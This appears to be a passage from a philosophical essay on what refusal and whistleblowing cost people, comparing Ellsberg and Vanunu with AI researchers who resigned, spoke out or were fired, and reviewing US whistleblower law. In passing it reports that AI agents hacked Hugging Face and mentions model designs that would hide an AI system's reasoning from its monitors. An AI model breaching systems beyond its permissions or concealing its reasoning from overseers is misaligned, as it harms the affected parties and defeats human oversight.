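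By then Rotblat could not have prevented any particular attack, but he could have informed the public. In 1946, when governments were arguing about how to control atomic weapons, voters had good reason to want to know that Groves, the head of the project, had regarded the bomb as a weapon against the Soviet Union. If Delmas is right that citizens can have a duty to inform the public even when this will not stop a wrong, Rotblat's silence in those years looks like a modest failure. Groves said much the same under oath in 1954, so after that Rotblat had little to reveal except his own reasons.

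He also warned the public in other ways, helping to set up an association of atomic scientists and a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. In the mid-1950s, a Japanese scientist told him what was in the radioactive dust from an American hydrogen bomb test. From this, Rotblat worked out how the bomb had been built and concluded that it was far more powerful than he had told television viewers. Brown says that Rotblat wrote his report on this without inside knowledge and despite official opposition. This campaigning probably did more for the people endangered by nuclear weapons than an early account of his resignation would have.

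### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg had helped the American war effort before he exposed it. AARP's *Where Are They Now?* (2010) describes him as a former Marine and "dedicated cold warrior" who went to Vietnam as a Defense Department consultant. According to ProgressiveHub, he also worked on nuclear war games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. He and a RAND colleague, Anthony Russo, were consulting for the Pentagon when they secretly photocopied the Pentagon Papers, a 7,000-page top-secret history of the Vietnam War. The documents contradicted what several administrations had told the public.

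Ellsberg first hoped that senators would read the papers aloud in the Senate, but that plan failed, according to Media Law Resource Center's *Daniel Ellsberg*. He then approached Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter he had met in Vietnam. Sheehan promised not to copy the documents but copied them anyway. In a 1971 legal memo that The Intercept (2023) obtained, he admitted that his source didn't know he had done so. Ellsberg therefore didn't fully control the first publication, though he had taken that risk by showing the documents to a reporter.

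The government obtained four injunctions, but other newspapers kept publishing, and the Supreme Court ruled for the press six to three. The decision protected the newspapers but left Ellsberg open to prosecution. Ellsberg writes in *Pentagon Papers* that he faced twelve felony counts and a possible 115 years in prison, while Russo faced three counts. According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*, the charges included theft and violation of the Espionage Act.

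The two men spent almost two years under indictment and more than four months in court. In 1973, Judge William Matthew Byrne dismissed every charge "with prejudice", so the government could not bring them again. White House agents had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist looking for ways to discredit him, and Byrne said that this and other government misconduct "offend a sense of justice." The jury never reached a verdict, so the dismissal does not settle whether Ellsberg was right to leak the papers.

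Ellsberg recalled in 2011 on NPR's *All Things Considered*, "I expected to go to prison for life" (WYSO, 2011). He may have been too pessimistic. Reader Supported News' *Why Daniel Ellsberg Tried to Get Prosecuted Near His Life's End* reports that the Justice Department had never before obtained an indictment like his. In 1957, the military had charged an army colonel under the Espionage Act for giving reporters secret information, but prosecutors dropped those charges. A lawyer might have told Ellsberg that life in prison was possible but far from certain. If duties depend on the losses a person can reasonably expect, leaking demanded somewhat less of him than he believed, though his courage depends on the losses he actually expected.

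The leak's effect is also hard to judge. Democracy Now! credits it with helping to end the war and bring down President Nixon. But the papers described past decisions, so they could not stop any particular operation. Their effect on Nixon came partly through the burglary and other crimes that his staff committed in response. Ellsberg could hardly have predicted those crimes, so they should not count when assessing his chance of success at the time he decided to leak the papers. He could reasonably hope to inform voters and Congress, and perhaps to shorten the war.

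### Vanunu and Dimona

Vanunu had a more direct part in what he exposed. He worked for almost nine years as a technician at Dimona, a nuclear site where, by his account, Israel made plutonium for weapons. He had signed a secrecy contract. In 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs, and later that year he resigned. He received severance pay and a letter praising his work, so he lost little by leaving. The next year he gave his photographs and a detailed account of the work to the *Sunday Times*.

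Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, abducted Vanunu in Italy on 30 September 1986 and took him secretly to Israel, according to Amnesty International (2010). His lawyer argued that Israel could not try him because agents had brought him there illegally, but the court disagreed, the news agency JTA reported. After a closed trial of more than a year, three judges convicted him of treason, aggravated espionage and collecting secret information to harm the state. Each count carried a maximum of life imprisonment, and the law also allowed the death penalty. The judges sentenced him to 18 years. They said they had taken into account his cooperation and solitary confinement, JTA reported at the time.

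Vanunu spent the first 11 years of his imprisonment in solitary confinement, which Amnesty International's *Israel and the Occupied Territories* calls cruel, inhuman or degrading. He lost his appeal in 1990. JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu’s Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision* (1990) reports that the judges wrote an 89-page ruling but at first released only the final paragraph, so outsiders could not check their reasoning.

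The state continued to punish Vanunu after his release in 2004 by forbidding him to go abroad or contact foreigners. He and a civil rights group petitioned Israel's Supreme Court (2004) against these restrictions. The court upheld them because it accepted that he knew more secrets and would reveal them, VOA reported. It again refused to lift them in 2019, according to The Jewish Press (2019). He still cannot leave Israel in 2026.

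Vanunu probably did not expect all of this when he spoke to the newspaper. A security official had warned him in 1984 about revealing secrets, so he must have known that he could go to prison if Israel caught him. But he was in London, and it would have been hard to foresee that he would be kidnapped in Italy and then spend 11 years alone in a cell. Even if he expected only an ordinary prison sentence, he risked far more by disclosing than he had by resigning.

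Vanunu's disclosure gave the world proof but did not change Israel's policy. In 2004, Fox News called the evidence of an Israeli nuclear arsenal overwhelming and said that much of it came from him. Israel still refused to confirm or deny that it had nuclear weapons, a policy Israelis call ambiguity.

### Duty, more than duty or betrayal

The American government said the newspapers were endangering national security by printing the papers, and Henry Kissinger, the National Security Adviser, called Ellsberg "the most dangerous man in America." The leak might have been wrong if it had seriously endangered people. But the documents were mainly a history of decisions and deceptions, and people were still dying in the war they described. Ellsberg had also approached legislators first. He has a strong claim to have acted permissibly under Delmas's three conditions.

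Whether Ellsberg *had* to leak the Pentagon Papers depends partly on how the cost ceiling works. If it rises with the harm, even a modest chance of shortening a war could require someone to risk many years in prison. If it is fixed, life imprisonment is more than the duty to expose can require. His past work raises his ceiling somewhat, though he seems to have contributed in good faith, believing in the cause at the time. He did have an obligation to make amends, but it is hard to believe it could require him to spend the rest of his life in prison.

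Taking the papers to senators was probably close to Ellsberg's duty, since they could question the government's conduct of the war and he risked less than he would by publishing. When that failed and he approached a reporter, he most likely did more than he had to. He may not have seen it that way, since his question "Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?" suggests he thought other people would, or should, do the same. That fits Davis's observation that whistleblowers often believe they are only doing their duty, though someone can sincerely believe this and still be asking too much of himself.

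People disagree more fundamentally about Vanunu, because his critics deny that he exposed a wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mordechai Vanunu's Crime* argues that he did something worse than treason by breaking faith with his country. On this view, the Holocaust gave Israelis a compelling reason to ensure their survival, even with nuclear weapons, and the policy of ambiguity spared them from facing what those weapons could do to other people. That is a weak reason to keep voters uninformed. A better defense of ambiguity is that it may deter enemies without pushing neighboring states to build their own bombs.

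If that defence is right, Vanunu betrayed a justified secret. The trial judges went further and found that he had collected and passed on information intending to harm state security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

His defenders dispute this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vanunu* presents the disclosure as "a citizen's duty". Vanunu believed that Israelis had a right to know about the weapons and to argue against them, and he went to a newspaper, not to an enemy such as Iraq. The article also cites the view that he only confirmed what the world had long suspected. That view supports the claim that he did little damage, but it also suggests that he told citizens less that was new. He probably turned a suspicion into something people could prove, which made the policy easier to debate and ambiguity harder to maintain.

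A complaint inside Dimona would have been useless, since the secrecy was government policy. It is less clear that Vanunu limited the harm as Delmas requires. He gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and figures for plutonium production, though voters needed to know only that the arsenal existed and roughly how large it was. But the newspaper feared a hoax and asked nuclear weapons experts to check his story, which they could not have done without detailed evidence.

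Even someone who thinks Vanunu was right to speak should hesitate to call it his duty. He had helped to make the material for the weapons, so he had a stronger reason to speak than an ordinary citizen who learned of them. But he revealed no plan to use the weapons, so he was informing the public rather than preventing an imminent attack. Informing the public is important, but a duty to risk decades in prison for it would be very demanding. So if the public had a right to know, Vanunu did much more than he had to. If Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity was justified, he was wrong to speak, however long he spent in prison.

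## What refusal and disclosure cost AI staff

Ellsberg risked life in prison, and Vanunu served 18 years. The AI employees who have publicly quit or challenged their employers since 2024 have mostly lost jobs, shares and the trust of their managers. Their disputes involved commercial rather than classified information, so their cases show what people risk by leaving or criticizing an AI company. To estimate what someone would risk by revealing a classified program's secrets, we have to look at criminal law.

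### Resigning over military work and safety

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 after the company agreed to make its AI available on the Defense Department's secure computing systems. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

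Kalinowski lost her job and a team she said she cared deeply about, but kept her profession. She said she would take a little time off and then continue building "responsible physical AI". She had also praised her colleagues and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and accepted that AI has an important role in national security. Someone who objects to all military AI would have fewer acceptable employers, so resigning might do more harm to their career.

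Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, gave up more in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the AI industry, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested, which meant he could not keep the shares. He would have lost them even if he had resigned silently, so the loss was part of what he gave up by refusing rather than by speaking out.

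Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then wrote publicly, without resigning first, that Coxon was "correct" and that AI could kill all humans. Such a general warning reveals no company secrets, so it is much safer for an employee than describing a particular test result, but it can still have some influence. Several lawmakers called for new rules that week, and the chief executives of both companies soon endorsed slowing the most advanced research. But OpenAI's AI agents had also hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, so it is hard to say how much of this response was due to Coxon.

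Staff at Google tried to change their employer's policy without leaving. In 2025, the company dropped its pledge not to build weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In April 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked it to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports their reasoning that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see how the military was using its models or enforce any limits it had negotiated. A third of the signers asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who signed, said the company had mainly responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders to sign good contracts.

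In May, the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The report doesn't give the terms, so the signers may have won some limits, but they did not persuade Google not to work with the Pentagon.

An employee who signs a letter and goes back to work may still be enabling the harm she objects to, so signing is not the same as abstaining. She may also find it hard to abstain while staying at the company. Google has supplied the Pentagon's three million personnel with Gemini, the same family of models it sells to everyone else. An engineer who improves Gemini can't decline only the military part of her work. If a transfer would not take her off the model, leaving is the smallest sacrifice that would end her contribution.

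Refusal was more effective in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire the following March. The resignations ended Google's contribution, but the project continued under Palantir. That contract was worth only a few million dollars. Companies now compete for billions, and those that refuse can face reprisals from the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses AI in wartime. An employer under such pressure has less room to accommodate staff who refuse.

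### Speaking out at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

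Kokotajlo's case shows unusually clearly the difference between what someone could lose by leaving and what they could lose by speaking out. If Kokotajlo had signed and left quietly, he would have lost his job but kept the $2 million. He risked the money by staying free to criticize. He was eventually able to keep it, but when he decided, he had good reason to think he would lose it.

A non-disparagement agreement can also stop an employee from saying she thinks the company is careless, even if she reveals nothing confidential, such as the results of a safety test. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because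 many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 is harder to interpret. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times reprinted from The Wall Street Journal. A month before the firings, a news site published details of the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and the company began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff were interested in messages to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and found that some of the three had set their chats with him to disappear. OpenAI fired the three a week later.

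OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, published in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company referred to "a significant breach of trust" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

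The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and METR declined to comment on the firings.

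By their own account, the three researchers had not revealed any wrongdoing to outsiders. They had argued inside OpenAI against model designs that would hide an AI system's reasoning from the people who monitor it, and they wanted outside evaluators to have more access. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, therefore went beyond the evidence when he said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", as Common Dreams reported. But OpenAI has not described the information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation, so an outsider cannot tell from this who is right.

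The firings can deter other staff in either case. An employee who doesn't know which conversations led to Korbak's firing may avoid outside evaluators entirely, and Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them. He wants companies to write clear rules for such contacts. Anthropic announced similar rules in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in a few categories such as model architectures. Rules like these make it less risky to raise a concern, because people know in advance what they are allowed to discuss.

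The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw from METR. So far it does not appear to have done so. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Other dismissals at OpenAI are disputed in much the same way. In April 2024, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. In January 2026, it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. An employer who wants to punish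 a critic can usually find another reason. Even when the employer has a good reason, it can't easily prove that this was the real one.

### What American law allows and punishes

A civilian in the United States can lawfully resign from a classified project, though a member of the armed forces can't simply leave. Resigning does not free the civilian to talk, because the secrecy agreement she signed to get her security clearance still binds her. An employee who stays but declines a task has less legal protection than one who resigns. Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it without giving a reason, so an employer can usually dismiss someone for refusing a lawful assignment.

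Under the Espionage Act, giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count, and the Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months for sending a news outlet one classified report. The ten years that Mara fears is the maximum for one count. She might get less if she pleaded guilty, or more if prosecutors charged her separately for several documents.

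An employee who stays within authorized channels has more protection, but how much depends on who employs her and what she reports. The United States has no single whistleblower law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the warning must concern | Limits in classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Illegality, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Leaves out intelligence agencies; classified facts may go only to authorized recipients |
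| Defense contractor law | Employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors | Wrongdoing in a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Leaves out work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence whistleblower laws | Intelligence staff and contractors | Illegality, serious abuses or dangers | Reports go to inspectors general or the intelligence committees; the executive branch does most of the enforcing |
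| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Securities or shareholder fraud, or breaches of securities rules | Does not cover danger as such |
| California's SB 53 | Some safety staff at frontier AI developers | Catastrophic risk | Cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets |

Sayidali and colleagues say private-sector whistleblower protection is tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings usually fall outside them. This is true of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is mainly about fraud and is the example given in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. But the law on defense contractors already covers warnings of danger. A researcher on a Pentagon contract who reports a deadly flaw to an inspector general may therefore be better protected than a colleague who finds the same flaw in a commercial chatbot.

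California's law protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety officer in Mara's program would fit that description well if he worked for a private developer. Mara, who was hired to improve the system, might not qualify even though she had read the same test results.

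None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to a journalist, and none can fully protect her career. Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but courts seldom review revocations, and without a clearance she can't do classified work for any employer.

Going to Congress may also have become riskier for contractors' staff. On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors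 to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that the White House presented the order as protection against congressional overreach. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

The order's requirements apply to companies that receive requests, so they do not obviously cover an employee who approaches a committee on her own. But they could still expose her. If she told a legislator about failed safety tests and the committee then asked her employer for the file, the company would have to alert the White House. If her team were small, officials might soon work out who had talked. The company would also have more reason to discourage staff from contacting Congress, since its contracts would be at stake.

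### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. It was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Twenty-two groups had written in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

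Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle that bill together with defense spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), and at the end of the month lawmakers were still trying to add provisions on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If neither measure passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

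The bill's main advance is that it would protect warnings about dangers that are not illegal. An employee could report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. She could also report security flaws that might let a foreign power steal the technology. She could take either report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own employer. If the employer retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay. The people protected by the original bill already include current and former employees and independent contractors (US Congress, 2025), although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defense bill amendment with adding contractors.

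That definition doesn't exclude people who hold security clearances, so the bill would probably cover private employees on classified contracts. However, it bans retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information, and it wouldn't legalize any classified disclosure that is now illegal. Mara could claim the bill's protection if she gave the test results to a cleared official with authority to receive them. If she gave them to a congressional aide without a clearance, she might be committing a crime, and the bill would not protect her.

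The bill would probably do less for government employees, because it covers employers engaged in commerce, a description that fits companies much better than federal laboratories. Government researchers would still depend mainly on the older laws for civil servants and intelligence staff.

Even for company employees, the bill would leave in place some of the pressures on Kokotajlo and the three OpenAI researchers. AIWI, an organization that advocates for AI whistleblowers, wants lawmakers to bar companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. It also wants courts to be able to intervene once there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated, rather than only after a dismissed employee has won her case. Finally, it wants the law to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger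 is serious and imminent. This last change would help someone who publishes a company's unclassified safety tests, but it would not help Mara unless Congress also changed the law on state secrets.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on Pentagon AI suppliers on 29 September 2026. It would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of any development that presents an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would have to inform Congress within seven days. Managers who hid a dangerous test failure could be breaking that rule, which would give an employee a clear violation to report. But contractors would also have to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats. If this led to closer monitoring, it would be harder for an employee to seek outside advice without her employer finding out.

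### How common retaliation is

The best large survey of American government staff dates from 2010, when about 42,000 federal employees responded. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, published the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Among respondents who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or threats of reprisal. The proportion was much the same in 1992.

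A one-in-three risk is serious but far from certain ruin. Mara should use the figure cautiously, though. The survey covered the whole federal workforce, where a typical report might concern wasted money, and managers may react more harshly to someone who threatens a major weapons program. The replies also reflect employees' perceptions, and some employees may have mistaken an ordinary bad appraisal for revenge or missed real retaliation.

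A third of the people who signed the Google letter hid their names, which is slight evidence of how AI companies treat staff who object. The figure reflects fear of punishment, not how often Google punishes people, and it leaves out employees who were too frightened to sign.

The individual cases have a similar bias. Resignations become news when the person announces them, and dismissals when someone disputes them. Researchers who transferred quietly, whose managers listened to them, or who decided that speaking was too dangerous leave almost no public record. We therefore can't work out from the cases of Kalinowski, Coxon and Kokotajlo what refusal or disclosure usually costs, even at the companies they left.

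They were also unusually well placed, because all of them worked for private American companies in a field with several rival employers and could explain themselves on social media. Much less is known about researchers in state-run laboratories or in the closed parts of company programs, where a secrecy agreement may forbid even a vague explanation. In a country with only one state laboratory, someone who resigned might have nowhere else to work in her field. If the government also refused to let her travel, as Israel still refuses Vanunu, she could lose far more by resigning than Kalinowski did.

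## Which costs excuse silence but not participation

One researcher who resigns may lose a job while another loses her whole profession, so whether a loss exceeds a cost ceiling depends on a person's circumstances as well as on what she does. The simplest cases involve losses that are certain. Suppose several people will die if the government deploys Mara's system, and exposing the tests would almost certainly prevent this. A loss above the ceiling makes her silence or her work permissible, while a smaller loss can at most excuse it.

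### From a lost promotion to a threat of death

A researcher may not stay silent or participate just to avoid losing a promotion. Nobody may let several people die to become a team leader, let alone help to kill them. Losing a promotion is also a poor excuse, because the hope of promotion does not overwhelm people as a serious threat can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a small loss has less weight, relative to its size, than a large one. On this view, a person might have to accept a headache if the benefit to others would be at least five times as great as her loss, but she might have to give up her legs or her life only if the benefit would be twenty or thirty times as great.

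Losing a job and some company shares is a serious setback, but a skilled AI researcher can usually recover from it. The loss is comparable to the serious car damage that Woollard thinks an owner must accept to get a heart attack victim to hospital. So if Mara is nearly certain to save several lives by exposing the tests, she should do it even if her managers will dismiss her. Barry might make an exception for someone whose shares are most of her savings, since he thinks Bob may refuse to sacrifice the house in which he has invested his savings. That exception is hard to extend to participation. A hired killer can't complain that he would lose his fee by refusing the job, and Mara's future salary would be payment for work that she now knows is likely to kill people.

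The difference between the two duties is clearest when Mara would lose her clearance and, with it, her career. Some philosophers count limits on a person's freedom to direct her own life as a cost, as well as pain and lost income. On their view, she may choose one career over another that would do slightly more good, even if both would suit her equally well. A researcher without a clearance might earn just as much in commercial software but lose the work she had planned her life around. That loss is a strong reason to let her stay silent about a wrong she never contributed to, but a much weaker reason to let her continue the work, because the freedom to choose a career does not include the freedom to choose one that involves helping to kill people.

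Mara's past work makes losing her career a weaker reason for silence. By staying silent, she would be letting the effects of her own earlier acts reach their victims, as the poisoner Unruh discusses does. She should probably give a warning that is very likely to work, even if it ends her career.

The prospect of five years in prison would normally permit silence, but philosophers disagree about whether it could also permit participation. *Morality and self-sacrifice, martyrdom and self-denial* holds that a person's basic rights limit the sacrifice that morality can require of her. Socrates risked his life by refusing an order from the Thirty, then the rulers of Athens, to seize an innocent man for execution. The paper treats his refusal as heroic rather than as something everyone must do. If liberty is also a basic right, Mara would do no wrong by continuing the work to avoid prison, and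 it would be heroic of her to refuse.

McMahan would say the threat at most excuses her. His view seems more plausible when a person's help is needed, because the man Socrates refused to seize had basic rights too. A limit that protects only the person under threat does not account for the rights of the people she would help to kill.

*Erdemovic case* (1997), a press release from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), reports that appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Dražen Erdemović had confessed to taking part in the execution of civilians at Srebrenica in 1995, and claimed that he would otherwise have died. Two judges in the majority, McDonald and Vohrah, reasoned that a soldier's job already carries a risk of dying, so the law can expect him to resist threats better than a civilian would.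 But they accepted that duress makes a person less blameworthy, and that a court might sometimes impose no punishment at all.

Judge Stephen dissented. Old English authorities had said it was better for a man "to die himself, than kill an innocent", but they had not considered cases in which the innocent would die anyway. Erdemović said he could not have saved anyone by refusing, and Stephen thought the reason for the English rule did not apply to such a case.

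Mara's position is easier to defend than Erdemović's. She is a civilian who would only enable the deaths, and a colleague may be able to take over her work. McDonald and Vohrah themselves questioned the relevance of several precedents that concerned only complicity in murder. If someone threatened to kill Mara for refusing, her continued work would at least be excusable. It might even be permissible if the program did not need her, just as Tom may add an unneeded load of waste to save himself.

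Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence of Duress*, notes that the judges' disagreement has left the law unsettled on whether duress excuses someone who kills innocent civilians to save his own life. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, recognizes duress. Its text, reproduced in *Duress*, requires a threat of imminent death or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. The person must act reasonably to avoid the threat and must not intend a greater harm than the one he avoids. Losing a job or career clearly falls short, and an ordinary prison sentence probably does too. The treaty deals with criminal guilt, not moral permission, but it reflects the common judgment that financial ruin does not excuse taking part in an atrocity.

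Silence under a threat of death is much easier to justify. In York's example, a village guard must risk her life only because she agreed to. York contrasts this with an agreement to play Russian roulette, which nobody has a good enough reason to make. A safety officer could in principle agree to risk his life for a good reason, but his contract is very unlikely to mention such a risk.

Violence short of death is harder to classify. Barry and colleagues observe that people generally think it wrong to break someone else's arm to save their own, but more acceptable to let the other person's arm break. The two injuries in that example are equal, but Mara would be weighing an injury against several deaths. Woollard's rescuer must accept broken legs to save one child, so a single beating might not excuse Mara from exposing the tests. But she could seldom be sure that her attackers would beat her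 only once.

The table gives the most plausible verdict for each loss, assuming that several lives are at stake and that Mara is enabling the harm rather than doing it herself.

| What Mara would lose | Silence about other people's wrongdoing | Silence about a danger from her own past work | Continuing to enable the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promotion | Wrong, unless disclosure is almost hopeless | Wrong, unless a warning is almost hopeless | Wrong |
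| Her job and equity | Wrong if disclosure is very likely to work, otherwise permissible | Wrong if a warning has a fair chance, otherwise permissible | Wrong |
| Her clearance and career | Permissible | Wrong if a warning is very likely to work, otherwise permissible | Wrong, though she is somewhat less to blame |
| Five years in prison | Permissible, except perhaps in a catastrophe | Permissible if she contributed innocently, otherwise perhaps only excusable | Disputed: excusable for McMahan, permissible if basic rights limit every duty |
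| Her life, or her safety from serious violence | Permissible | Permissible if she contributed innocently, otherwise at least excusable | Excusable, and perhaps permissible if the program does not need her |

A researcher who aims a system at people is doing harm herself, and even a threat of death would usually only excuse her act, not justify it.

### Whether personal losses count against negative duties

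The disputed verdicts in the last column depend on whether a person's own losses can weigh against a negative duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three views. On one view, her losses weigh against every duty, but negative duties are stronger and so take more to outweigh. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least a hundred others, and that a person may count her own life as ten. She could not kill just to save herself. But if she were among those saved, the killing might need to save only ninety people instead of a hundred.

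Judith Jarvis Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe hold that effects on the agent in particular cannot make killing permissible. If their view extends to enabling, every entry in the last column becomes "wrong", and Mara can at most be excused. The asymmetry is then as large as it can be, because no personal cost, however great, lifts the duty to abstain.

Jonathan Quong and Kamm defend an intermediate position, that personal losses count against some negative duties but not others. Suppose someone has thrown a heavy man off a cliff and he is about to crush you. Many people think you may destroy him with a ray gun to save yourself, although he has done nothing wrong. Some also think you may divert a runaway trolley away from yourself and towards a bystander, but not stop it by throwing an innocent person in front of it. The trolley cases differ in whether you use someone's death as a means.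 The people at risk from Mara's system would die as a side effect, so a threat to her life might count in favor of continuing, but these cases do not suggest that a threat to her salary would.

Kagan asks of the last two views why a loss should count against some duties but not others. The first view avoids this question, and Woollard's account of imposition partly answers it for the other two. Mara's authority over her own body and skills limits what she owes to strangers, but it doesn't entitle her to help kill them. This explains why a loss counts for more against a duty to rescue than against a duty not to harm. It doesn't show that the loss never counts against the duty not to harm, and the case of the heavy man on the cliff suggests that it sometimes does.

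On all three views, Mara must accept losing her job rather than continue. The views differ in her case only if she faces prison or violence for refusing.

### Mara's losses in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the ceilings interact with the chance of success. Only their relative sizes matter. Let losing a promotion count as 5, losing a job as 15, losing a career as 30, five years in prison as 60 and death as 95. Let the ceiling be 50 for the duty not to enable harm, 35 for warning people about one's own past work and 20 for exposing wrongs one never contributed to. The ceiling of 35 applies to Mara, and the ceiling of 20 to the cleaner who found a printout of the tests.

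If disclosure is certain to work, both Mara and the cleaner must accept the loss of a job. The loss of a career, at 30, is above the cleaner's ceiling for speaking but below Mara's, so it releases only the cleaner. Prison exceeds all three ceilings, so with these numbers it would even permit Mara to continue the work. Someone who agrees with McMahan would raise the ceiling for abstaining above 95.

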